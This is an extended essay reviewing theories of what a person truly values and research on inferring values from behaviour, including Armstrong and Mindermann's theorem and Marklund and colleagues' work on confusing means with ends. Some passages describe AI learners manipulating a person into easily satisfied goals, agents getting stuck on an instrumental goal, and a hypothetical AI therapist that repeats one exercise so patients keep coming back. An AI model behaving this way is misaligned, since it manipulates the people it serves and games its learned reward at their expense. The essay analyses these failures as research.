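The test depends on some idea of what makes a life good, and philosophers disagree about that. Some say pleasure, others say getting what one desires, and others say that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Butlin uses a list of such things as a rough check, which includes pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement, and excellence in work and play. By this list, the accountant's partnership was good for her at least as an achievement, even though she finds it dull.

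Such a list doesn't determine who Ruth's friends should be, or how much of her career she should give up for them. Those depend on her own values, so a system built to promote the list directly and ignore what people value couldn't settle them.

### What a person would choose

Economists often define a preference as a disposition to choose. Ruth prefers A to B if, given her state and the state of the world, she would take A when she could have either. Her true values would then be all her dispositions to choose, including those for choices she will never face. This definition covers everything people act on, such as a promise to a friend who has died, and it doesn't require an outsider to judge which of their aims are worthwhile. It also doesn't specify how the mind produces choices, so economists can model people's behaviour without knowing their reasons.

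Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that a value learner needs to know about the mental processes that produce people's choices. In a task called Less Is More, a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and gets the treats from the tray she doesn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five, even though they understand the rule. A value learner that looked only at their choices would wrongly infer that they prefer two treats to five.

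Sotala also points out that people's existing preferences may not show what matters to them in a new situation. American law traditionally gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes were invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Someone could have guessed that most landowners would lose little if planes flew over, but only if they knew why landowners wanted to control the air and not just that they preferred unlimited control.

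Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people construct their preferences from reasons. In their model, a person evaluates each option by several separate standards, weighs the results if she can, and then decides. Suppose the accountant scores the partnership track 8 for money and standing and 3 for free time, and scores the easier job 5 and 7. If she weights the two standards equally, the easier job wins by 12 to 11. If money and standing count one and a half times as much, the partnership track wins by 15 to 14.5. If she has never settled on a weight, her choice may depend on what she was thinking about that day, and she may have no lasting preference.

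Preferences also adapt to what is available, as Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued. A woman whose family never let her study may eventually stop wanting to. If her true values are whatever she is disposed to choose, a system that kept her at home would give her what she values.

### Pleasure and the experience machine

Another candidate is whatever gives a person pleasure, in proportion to how strong and lasting the pleasure is. Pleasure seems good in itself for whoever feels it. Babies and animals can feel it, although they have no opinions about how their lives should go. This view also gives the right answer for the three-year-olds, who would enjoy five treats more than two.

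The standard objection to the view that people value only pleasure comes from Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment. Suppose scientists could stimulate Ruth's brain so that she seemed to be raising a happy child and writing a great novel while she floated in a tank. She would choose the experiences beforehand, and once inside she would believe they were real. Nozick thought people had good reason to refuse, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and the tank would give them only the experience. But if pleasure is all Ruth values, a helpful system should put her in the tank. Butlin takes this as a reason to be wary of any target that gives a high score to simulated experience or direct brain stimulation.

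Some of the reluctance to enter Nozick's experience machine may be inertia. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine finding out that they were already in one. When he told them nothing about their lives outside, nearly half chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's argument, but the students who chose to leave would have had little reason to if they had cared only about pleasure.

### The innate reward function

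People learn to enjoy many of the things that give them pleasure. Butlin considers whether their true values might instead be found in the reward function that guides this learning. He defines a person's reward function as her innate disposition to treat stimuli as having values for the purpose of learning what to value. A normal human reward function gives positive values to food, sex and some social interactions, and negative values to injury and illness. It doesn't include ice cream, books, sports or particular friendships, because people have to learn to value these.

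In one sense, this makes the reward function a person's most fundamental values. If Ruth had grown up in another country, she would love different dishes and people, but injury would still hurt her.

Butlin asks whether a life with a lot of reward would be a good one. Such a life would include plenty of food, little physical suffering and, if social reward requires real friends and relatives, good relationships. Happiness would probably follow. Knowledge and achievement are the goods most likely to be missing. But psychologists have found that people explore, play and pursue goals for their own sake, and some researchers propose that this is partly because progress in learning is itself rewarding. On that theory, a child who goes from solving 20% of her puzzles to solving 60% is rewarded for the improvement but gets no reward from puzzles she has already mastered.

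Sotala describes a simulation by Satinder Singh and colleagues that suggests why evolution might have produced such rewards. The simulated agents could do nothing useful for the first half of their lives. They did best overall when they were rewarded for learning simple skills during this "childhood", because they needed those skills later. A high-reward life might therefore include learning and even excellence, and so much of what is on Butlin's list.

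Butlin nevertheless has three reasons to be pessimistic. One is that reinforcement learning theory treats reward as something an agent receives from its environment, while a person's brain has to work out how rewarding something is from sights, tastes and so on, and then generate the reward signal itself. The computer scientist Andrew Barto infers that the theory's "agent" corresponds to only part of the mind. If so, someone could have a high-reward life by lying in bed while a machine stimulated the right part of her brain.

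Butlin's next reason is that nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward. If pleasure is reward, any very pleasant life is highly rewarding, including one in the experience machine, but this doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward or one kind of reward among several.

He also doubts that people have reward functions at all. The brain learns values through several systems, and if these use different reward functions, no single one is the person's reward function. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people learn and choose. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adds that people's reward functions change with age and social setting.

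Besides Butlin's three reasons, friendship gives us reason to doubt that innate rewards are a person's true values. If an equally warm and amusing stranger replaced Ruth's oldest friend, the innate rewards in her life might stay the same. Ruth and most other people would still say she had lost something important.

### Separating the signal from the target

Part of the difficulty is that reward in reinforcement learning both teaches the agent and is what the agent is supposed to maximise. In a talk in May 2026, de Font-Reaulx argued that nothing in a person can play both roles, because whatever teaches people must be simple enough to be innate, like the sweetness of sugar, while what they try to achieve may be as sophisticated as fairness.

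He has two objections to the view that people ultimately pursue innate reward signals. First, the view would make science and love merely means of getting more of the signals that food and sex produce. Second, it implies that the best possible life is spent pressing a button that produces the signal, yet people regard milder versions of this, such as compulsive doomscrolling, as pathological. Even AI agents may not pursue reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that trained agents do not generally optimise the reward used to train them.

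Reward might instead consist in achieving goals that a person has acquired, such as her children's happiness. De Font-Reaulx replies that people have to learn such goals, and that they need something to aim at while learning. Goals they haven't acquired yet can't be that aim.

His own view, which is close to Wentworth and Lorell's, is that reward signals are evidence of a hidden quantity he calls basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and maximise. He compares the signals to the image on the retina, which people use to judge distance. The mind can still use the usual update rule, so its estimate still settles around the average signal.

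Suppose a meal has a basic value of 4 and the signal is sometimes 3 and sometimes 5, but averages 4. The estimate will settle around 4. If sugar adds 3 to every signal, the estimate will settle around 7, however many meals the person eats. De Font-Reaulx accepts that learning from a systematically misleading signal fails in this way, but people can also correct an estimate by reasoning. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

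People then have a reason not to press the button, as they do on Wentworth and Lorell's account. Another consequence, described in a forum comment by paul dfr, is that an agent unsure whether its reward signals are accurate has a reason to avoid irreversible actions.

But a value learner would need to know what makes the basic value of the meal 4 rather than 7. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value as the quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes a person's estimates of it accurate. His example is Kurt, who devotes his whole life to holiness. A psychologist can explain everything Kurt does without believing that holiness exists, but someone who wants to help him has to know whether he is wrong about holiness.

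### Concepts with feelings attached

Sotala suggests that human values are learned concepts rather than the rewards people learn from. In his view, these concepts cover situations in which a person has previously received rewards, and she comes to value those situations for their own sake. The brain marks the concepts at least partly with affect, a positive or negative feeling that can change with circumstances.

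Suppose a girl's parents praise her whenever she tells the truth. She forms a concept of honesty that covers all these occasions, and the concept comes to feel good. If she still cares about honesty after the praise stops, it has become one of her values; otherwise, it was only a way to get praise.

This account explains how simple rewards could produce abstract values, and how people apply those values to new situations. Sotala finds some support in a program that learned to play Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, it represented some different-looking positions as similar because their expected rewards were similar. Feelings about ideas also predict what people do. In one study, teenagers' feelings about images they associated with health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours.

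A learner could therefore try to map a person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. This would produce some odd values. In another of Sotala's examples, someone who is afraid of snakes turns down trips to the zoo, then becomes anxious about any situation where she might be invited. Avoiding invitations seems to fit the definition of a value, but she would probably call it a problem. The map would also miss things that people care about calmly. Paul dfr says that having a room to sleep in is among the things he cares about most, yet he feels very little when he thinks about it.

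Sotala admits that his account doesn't fully explain inner conflict. An addict's wish to stop could consist of bad feelings about being a drug user, but explaining why he keeps taking the drug requires a further theory. Like Byrnes, Sotala also doubts that reflection must lead a person to one final set of values. If it doesn't, he suggests, a learner might nudge her towards values that are easy to satisfy, but only if she approves of this, judging by her present values.

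### Desires that a person endorses

Harry Frankfurt described this kind of approval in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that moves her to act. In *Frankfurt’s Compatibilism*, Sider describes a second-order volition as "a wanting that something be your will". A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work.

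Frankfurt contrasts two addicts who both want to take a drug and want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on the desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on.

Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his distinction suggests that a person's true values are the desires she wants to act on. This accounts for the difference between the accountant, who stands by her desire, and the heroin user, who wants to be rid of his.

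Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it isn't clear why it should have more authority than the others. A third-order desire approving of it would raise the same question. The view also implies that the wanton, and perhaps a toddler, has no true values.

A more troubling case is a gay man whose church has taught him that his love for another man is sinful, and who sincerely wants to stop feeling it. If endorsement determines his true values, his love is not one of them, just as the heroin user's craving is not a true value. And if Byrnes is right that people mostly endorse what would impress those they admire, the man's congregation has partly decided what his true values are.

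### What a better-informed person would want

The man might change his mind if he knew more, for instance if he met happy gay couples or learned that some of what his church had told him was false. Many philosophers therefore identify a person's good with what she would desire if she had full information or full experience, as Dorsey summarises these theories, rather than with what she desires now.

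In his 1986 version, Peter Railton asks what an informed person would want for his actual, ignorant self, because the two have different needs. Someone who knew everything would not need a library card, for example, but might want his ignorant self to get one. Railton also describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. A Lonnie who knew all about his own body would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

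Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to everyone at once, with an AI system acting where people's better-informed wishes agree.

These theories allow people to be wrong about what is good for them without appealing to a standard unrelated to what they care about. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) says that something like this view has been his best guess about ethics, but he has doubts. He worries about indeterminacy, circularity and what he calls passivity, and Ruth's decision could involve all three.

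Suppose one version of Ruth becomes fully informed by living for twenty years as a parent and then learning about life without children. Another version does the same in the opposite order. The first may be unable to wish she had never had a child she loves, while the second may find it hard to see the appeal of being a parent. They know the same facts but give different advice, so there may be no definite answer to what Ruth would want with full information.

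If she tries to find the right procedure by asking which one her ideal self would choose, her reasoning is circular, because she needs a procedure to know who her ideal self is.

Passivity is the problem of treating one's values as something for a hypothetical person to decide. Carlsmith argues that people can't forever try to approximate the selves they would become, and must actively create themselves, often now. He thinks the rest of the theory is fairly ordinary. People can be wrong about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how much authority to give to the opinions of a wiser version of themselves.

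Knowing more could also make someone's desires worse. A fully informed Lonnie would know vividly how heroin feels, and might want it.

### The machine and the addict

In the table below, Ruth refuses the experience machine because she wants a real life, even if it is less pleasant. The addict buys heroin every day, no longer enjoys it much, and wants to stop. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions. The table includes de Font-Reaulx's basic value as a variant of the reward view.

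| If true values are... | Should a helper put Ruth in the machine? | Should a helper get the addict his heroin? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions to choose | No, because she refuses | Yes, because he keeps choosing it |
| Whatever gives pleasure | Yes | Probably not, because he no longer enjoys it much |
| The innate reward function | Yes if reward is a signal in the brain; no if it requires real food and friends | Yes if reward is a signal in the brain; otherwise probably not |
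| Basic value | No, if the machine's signals are misleading evidence | No, if the drug's signals are misleading evidence |
| Concepts with feelings attached | Probably not, if she feels strongly about living a real life | Unclear, because he may have good feelings about heroin and bad ones about being an addict |
| Desires the person endorses | No | No |
| Better-informed desires | Probably not, though an informed Ruth would know how pleasant the machine is | Probably not, though an informed addict would still know the rush |

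Endorsement gives the clearest answers, and probably the ones most people would accept. However, this is partly because Ruth and the addict both have firm opinions about their desires. If Ruth wholeheartedly wanted to live in the machine, endorsement would imply that she should. Endorsement also gives no clear answer about whether she should have a child, because she doesn't know which of her desires she wants to follow.

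Changing a detail would affect other entries too. If heroin still gave the addict enormous pleasure and did little harm to the rest of his life, the pleasure view would favour supplying it. If Ruth had just had a terrible month, she might accept the machine, and her dispositions to choose would then favour it.

### Whether there is a single answer

A sceptic about true values would say that once we know everything the heroin user does, enjoys and endorses, and everything he would want with more information, there is no further fact about what he truly values. Asking for one would be like asking whether India or Russia is *truly* bigger when we already know that India has more people but much less land.

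The best argument for this is that the candidates answer different questions. Dispositions to choose help predict what he will buy, a reward function might explain how he came to want it, and endorsement concerns which of his desires he stands by. People expect his "true values" to answer all these questions and also determine how to help him, but there is no reason one thing should do all that. Even together, the candidates may not be enough. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, would add how the person divides up his options.

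The sceptic can still say that people make mistakes. Lonnie, for example, wants to feel better but is wrong to think that milk will help. The sceptic can also treat some candidates as better guides than others. Someone who needs to feed a country cares more about its population than its area. Similarly, someone who wants to help the addict has good reason to listen to his wish to stop rather than just count his purchases.

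The candidates also agree much of the time. People choose to avoid kidney disease, suffer when they have it, endorse their wish to avoid it, and would still want to avoid it if they knew more. Doctors don't need to settle which of these facts makes the disease bad before treating it. Scepticism seems right to me about cases like Ruth's, but it matters much less for most of medicine.

### Norms for an assistant

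A person's preferences can drift, or change because she adopts a new way of life, without her becoming any better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no good reason to give one set of her preferences authority over the others. They propose aligning an AI system with norms suited to its role rather than with her preferences, much as people expect different things from a tutor and a bodyguard.

They think developers already do something like this. When annotators compare a language model's replies, they usually judge whether the replies are helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which one they would want for themselves.

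For a general assistant, the norms would include admitting uncertainty about what a person values, recognising that some options may not be comparable, respecting her values, and not harming other people. Such an assistant would help Ruth understand life with and without a child and leave the choice to her, rather than try to calculate whether she should have one. That seems better than acting on any of the definitions in the table.

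Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people a system affects should negotiate its norms. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a language model that could write copyrighted stories, but the paper suggests that copyright holders might still get a veto, because what users enjoy isn't the only consideration.

However, these norms depend on some account of what is good for people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. Suppose the heroin user asks his assistant to find him a new dealer. To follow the norm, the assistant has to decide that the user's wish to stop is one of his values and his craving is not, which assumes something like Frankfurt's view. The assistant is also supposed to let his values change in acceptable ways without manipulating him, so someone has to decide which changes are acceptable. The negotiators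 can't avoid these questions either, because they have to judge whether a proposed norm would make people's lives better or worse.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that professions manage without a complete theory. Doctors ask for informed consent and treat infections, although they have never agreed on what well-being is. This reply works well in the many situations where the candidates agree, and an assistant could do much useful work in those.

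It helps less with the gay man who wants to stop loving another man. An assistant that helps him try respects the values he endorses, but may do him serious harm. If it refuses, it overrides his judgement about his own life. It could ask him whether his church might be wrong, as a good friend probably would, but then it would be influencing which values he ends up with.

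## What can be inferred from choices

Even if people agreed on which of a person's values an assistant should serve, the assistant would still have to find out what those values are. It will often have a long record of what the person has done but few statements from her, so it matters how much it can infer from choices alone. Her choices depend on both what she wants and how well she pursues it, and the record does not separate the two.

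Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this problem into mathematical form. They describe a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. Her policy, π, is what the planner produces from R:

π = p(R)

The learner observes π and has to work out both p and R. This is like being told that two numbers add up to 12 and having to work out both.

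### Three explanations for one choice

Suppose Alice always chooses vegetables over ice cream. Each row of this table explains all her choices.

| Planner | Reward for vegetables | Reward for ice cream | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Vegetables |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Ice cream |
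| Indifferent: takes vegetables whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

The same construction works for everything a person does. One reward function gives 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. Paired with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, it reproduces her whole policy. The negative of that reward function, paired with a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, reproduces it too. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

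More observation can't solve this, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Researchers already knew about milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so a helper doesn't need to know which version is correct. Some other reward functions fit an optimal agent in one environment but not in another, so a learner can tell them apart by watching the agent in enough environments. When the planner is unknown, the possible reward functions can differ in ways that matter to a helper, and watching the person in more environments doesn't settle which is correct.

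*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by one of the two, compares this with a pair of physical theories that make identical predictions. No experiment can change the theories' relative probability. This doesn't matter in practice for a physicist, who can use either one, but it does for Alice, because a helper has to choose what to cook.

A helper can't protect her by being cautious either. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the worst mistake is to serve a dish worth −1 when she could have had one worth 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case expected loss to 1, and no other method does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that generalises this: whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half the largest possible loss.

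### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The theory that Alice hates vegetables and always picks what she hates seems needlessly complicated, so one might expect the rule to exclude it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of both. For any pair that fits Alice's behaviour, this program can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself, because running the planner on the reward function produces that behaviour. The indifferent pair and the other two pairs built directly from her behaviour each add only a line or two of code to it, so all three are close to the shortest possible explanation.

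A pair that people would find reasonable probably needs more bits, because it has to specify where Alice goes wrong and by how much. Suppose her behaviour takes a million bits to describe, the indifferent pair adds 100 bits, and the reasonable pair adds 5,000. If each extra bit halves a pair's initial probability, as it does on the usual version of the rule, the learner will start out almost certain that Alice wants nothing. No observation will change this, since both pairs predict the same choices.

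The rule also can't reliably separate the reasonable pair from its mirror image, because reversing the signs of the rewards and of the planner takes only a few bits. A learner might slightly favour one of the two, but which one, and by how much, would depend on the programming language rather than on Alice.

One could also object that the whole argument depends on the choice of language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the reasonable pair, but only if they already knew that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs.

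"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that the odd pairings of wants and decision rules are simple, but only conjectures that the reasonable pairing is more complex. The evidence for the conjecture is qualitative. A full account of someone's biases would have to include details such as why arbitrary numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and people within one culture disagree about which choices are rational. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour without finding one. The conjecture seems likely to be true, though this long failure doesn't prove that no simple way exists.

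Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the behaviour it copies. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three simple pairs, but not a pair that combines the indifferent pair in half of all situations with the rational pair in the other half.

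### What people assume about each other

People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to them too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will let a learner infer the rest.

Two weak assumptions are enough to rule out two explanations of Alice's choices. If people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, Alice isn't anti-rational (systematically choosing against what she wants), and if their choices would change when the rewards changed, she isn't indifferent to the rewards either.

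However, neither assumption rules out the pair in which every action is its own reward. On that explanation, a man who drives to his old address by mistake wanted to go there, and a heroin user wants each dose he buys. To rule it out, a learner also has to assume something about rewards, for instance that people care about a limited range of things such as health, company and rest, and not about arbitrary turns of a steering wheel. Nearly everyone would accept this for the driver. But to interpret the heroin user's choices, the learner has to assume which of his desires count as his values, and people disagree about that.

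Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built more specific assumptions into a learner, allowing for people who have false beliefs or who change their minds as a temptation gets closer. Human participants shown the same choices also explained some of them as systematic errors, and seemed to allow for this when they inferred preferences. This supports the idea that people share such assumptions, though the learner could only recognise the errors its designers had thought of.

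Economists usually make the stronger assumption that people are rational, which can be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world. The researchers inferred buyers' preferences under the existing taxes, then predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel would benefit most Danes, raise more revenue and reduce pollution. If Denmark tried this, sales figures could test the prediction about what people buy, but they couldn't test in the same way whether buyers would be better off. An economist who treated the same buyers as anti-rational would predict identical sales and conclude that the reform had harmed them.

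A learner could also look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a woman playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens, but he is playing very confidently. She stays in rather than folding. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. Her choice is rational in both cases, although the two reward functions are exact opposites.

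An observer could settle the question by knowing that she was thinking about the cards and not about Bob's manner, or by watching her play when she already knows Bob's hand and assuming she is rational. With a human player, the harder task is to identify which process in her brain represents the cards. The brain-imaging studies of planning and habit are an early step toward this, but they are far from identifying a motive like hers.

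### A small probability of the wrong explanation

A learner may try to be safe by keeping a small probability on explanations it considers unlikely, but this can cause trouble when the learner can influence people.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of manipulative adverts. A system that shows them to people might conclude from the resulting purchases that people really like the products, but the purchases also fit the explanation that the adverts overrode what people wanted.

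Suppose a learner assigns a probability of 99% to the second explanation, and a woman's present life is worth 10 by her own reward function. The learner could manipulate her into pursuing a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Her life would then be worth 9.5 by her original reward function, but 100 if the new goal counted as what she really wanted. The expected value of manipulating her is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.4, which is more than 10. A learner that maximised expected reward would therefore manipulate her, despite assigning a 99% probability to this making her worse off.

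### When Alice eats for her health

Even if Alice is sensible and her choice of vegetables is no mistake, a learner could misunderstand it. Alice is an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), which points out that she may enjoy vegetables more than ice cream, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she enjoys them, an assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier kind of ice cream.

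In the second case, she wants health for its own sake (a terminal goal) and vegetables as a means to health (an instrumental goal). In reinforcement learning terms, the vegetables have a low reward but a high value.

Marklund and colleagues model how people compare two short sequences of events, such as two clips of a robot at work. A person gives each sequence a score:

score = reward collected so far + value function of the state where it ends

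She then chooses between the sequences by the logistic rule. But the standard method of learning from human comparisons assumes that her score includes only the reward within the sequence, not what she expects to happen afterward.

Here is what this does to Alice, with invented numbers.

| | Pleasure of eating it | Later effect on her health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | −1 | 8 | 7 |
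| Ice cream | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The totals differ by 2, so she chooses vegetables 88% of the time. The standard learner infers from this that eating vegetables is more rewarding than eating ice cream by 2, when it is less rewarding by 4. The learner counts the future benefit as part of the pleasure of the meal.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the value function instead of the reward function. Suppose a person compares pairs of single steps that start from the same state, and these comparisons link all the states to each other, directly or through a chain. The reward of the starting state is the same on both sides, so it cancels out, leaving only the difference in value between the two states where the steps end. The learner wrongly treats this as a difference in reward. With unlimited data, the reward function it learns equals the value function plus a constant. With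 longer sequences, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

### Getting stuck halfway

Marklund and colleagues use a small example to show that this mistake can lead to the worst possible result, even though a helper rewarded for reaching valuable states might be expected to head in the right direction.

The three states are a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward, M. At each step in the common state or the instrumental goal, the agent can stay or try to move. Moving from the common state succeeds only with a small probability, ε. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal. After one step there, the agent returns to the common state.

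Let M be 20 and ε be 1 in 100. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. Each round trip takes an average of 102 steps and earns −1 + 20 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. An agent that never leaves the common state earns 0. One that moves to the instrumental goal and stays there earns −1 on every step from then on, the worst possible average.

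We need the value function to see what a mistaken learner would do. Only differences in value matter, so we can set the value of the common state to 0. Measured relative to the best average of 0.19 per step, the value is then about 18.6 at the instrumental goal and 19.8 at the terminal goal. The two are close because the instrumental goal is one step from the terminal goal.

The table gives the average reward per step for an agent that starts in the common state. In the middle column, the learner has every reward right except that it assigns 1 to the instrumental goal instead of −1. In the last column, it uses the value function as its reward function.

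| Policy | True average | Average with the small mistake | Average using the value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always try to move | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Reach the instrumental goal and stay | −1 | 1 | 18.6 |

Both mistaken learners stay at the instrumental goal. Being there was valuable only because the agent was about to move on, but the learners collect that value again on every step and never move on.

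A small mistake is enough to make staying at the instrumental goal look better than always moving. If the learner assigns a reward of x to the instrumental goal and is right about the other two states, staying there earns x per step, while always moving earns (x + 20)/102. Staying looks better when x is greater than 20/101, or about 0.2, which is 1% of the reward for the terminal goal.

Marklund and colleagues measure the mistake differently, by how far the learned rewards have shifted from the true reward function towards the value function:

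learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value function

Here β is the degree of confusion between means and ends, not the rationality parameter of the logistic rule. With M = 20 and ε = 1 in 100, the learner settles on the worst policy once β exceeds about 6%. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1 in 1,000, a β of about 0.2% is enough. The main theorem shows more generally that any β, however small, leads to the worst policy when M is large enough and ε is small enough, as long as β doesn't shrink to zero.

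### Does this happen outside the example?

Something similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. In work by Borja Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018, an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The function rewarded being near the key, and finishing would have ended the game.

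Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, first for a minute and then for longer. A system that learned from therapists' transcripts might treat the one-minute exercise as good in itself. It could then repeat the exercise forever, because a cured patient would stop coming. A company would probably notice and fix this, but the system might then get stuck on another step of the treatment.

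They acknowledge that their theorem about small confusions covers only the three-state example. They expect the problem to occur more widely when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable, easily revisited states have below-average rewards, but they leave the proof to future work. They also think their definition of confusion is probably too strict to fit real systems exactly, since a learned reward function is unlikely to be a neat mixture of reward and value.

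Another limit is that people have to forecast how much reward a state will lead to. The theorem that predicts the worst policy assumes that a person already knows this amount for the case where everything goes as well as possible. If, in year five, the accountant had compared two versions of her career, her score for the one ending in partnership would have included pleasure that never came. A learner that copied her value function would copy that error.

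### Separating means from ends

An obvious remedy is to give the learner the right model. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describe a method that learns the reward function and the value function together and includes both in each score.

If two sequences end in the same state, the value function cancels out, and any preference between them must come from the rewards along the way. An assistant could ask Alice to compare two weeks of meals that would leave her equally healthy, one with ice cream and one without. If she prefers the week with ice cream, she probably likes the taste. This inference depends on Alice believing that the two weeks are equally healthy, so the assistant may have to ask about her beliefs too.

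Another approach rewards actions instead of states. Each action's reward is its advantage, which is its value minus the value of the best action available. In the three-state example, moving on from the instrumental goal has an advantage of 0 and staying there has an advantage of about −1.2, so an agent with these rewards would move on. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Bradley Knox and colleagues, who point out that exact advantages preserve the best policy. But the agents that Knox's group trained on approximate advantages did poorly. This makes the approach less attractive, since anything learned from people's choices will be approximate.

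### What a wrong human model costs

A model of how people choose can be wrong because it leaves out what they expect to happen next. Whether an error matters depends on what kind it is.

An error about how consistent people are can be harmless. Suppose the learner assumes that Alice's rationality parameter is 1 when it is really 2. She chooses between two dishes whose rewards differ by 1 and picks the better one 88% of the time, so the learner infers a difference of 2. If it makes the same error everywhere, it doubles every difference but still ranks all her options correctly.

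A learner that misjudges how patient someone is can rank her options in the wrong order. Suppose she discounts by 30% a year and is choosing between a job worth 10 that starts now and a job worth 12 that starts in a year. The later job is worth 12 × 0.7 = 8.4 to her today, so she tends to choose the earlier one. A learner that has the correct value for the first job, but assumes she discounts by only 5% a year, will infer that the second is worth 8.4/0.95, or about 8.8. If both jobs could later start at the same time, it will recommend the first, even though the second is worth more to her. A learner that overlooks anticipation, as in the holiday example, can make a similar mistake.

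*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A learner that assumed he was giving in to short-term pleasures might conclude that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

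### Learning the biases from data

Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could discover them for itself. They avoided the impossibility result by assuming that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that she plans fairly well or that the learner already knows what she wants in some of those tasks.

Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated agents. Each agent moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious, or likely to be tempted by a smaller reward nearby. Each type also had a version that made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network on 8,000 demonstrations to infer how an agent planned and what it wanted. They then planned new routes using the learned rewards and measured what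 share of the maximum true reward these routes collected.

Learning the agents' biases was better on average than assuming the wrong ones. A network that assumed perfect planning collected 67% of the possible reward, and one that assumed the logistic rule collected 80%. Learning how the agents planned raised this to 86%, or to 90% if the learner was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations.

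But the neural network also planned poorly, and in many cases this outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. The table shows the results for an agent that planned perfectly.

| How the learner modelled the agent's planning | Moves predicted correctly on new grids | Possible reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| An exact planning algorithm | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| A network that started from near-perfect planning and then adapted | 63.6% | 88.5% |
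| A network that started with no assumption about planning | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The network without a starting assumption predicted the agent's actions best but learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. Several moves are often equally good on these grids, so the percentages in the middle column are a rough measure. Even so, the result clearly illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A company that judged its value learner by how well it predicted users' behaviour would have chosen this network, which collected 2.6%.

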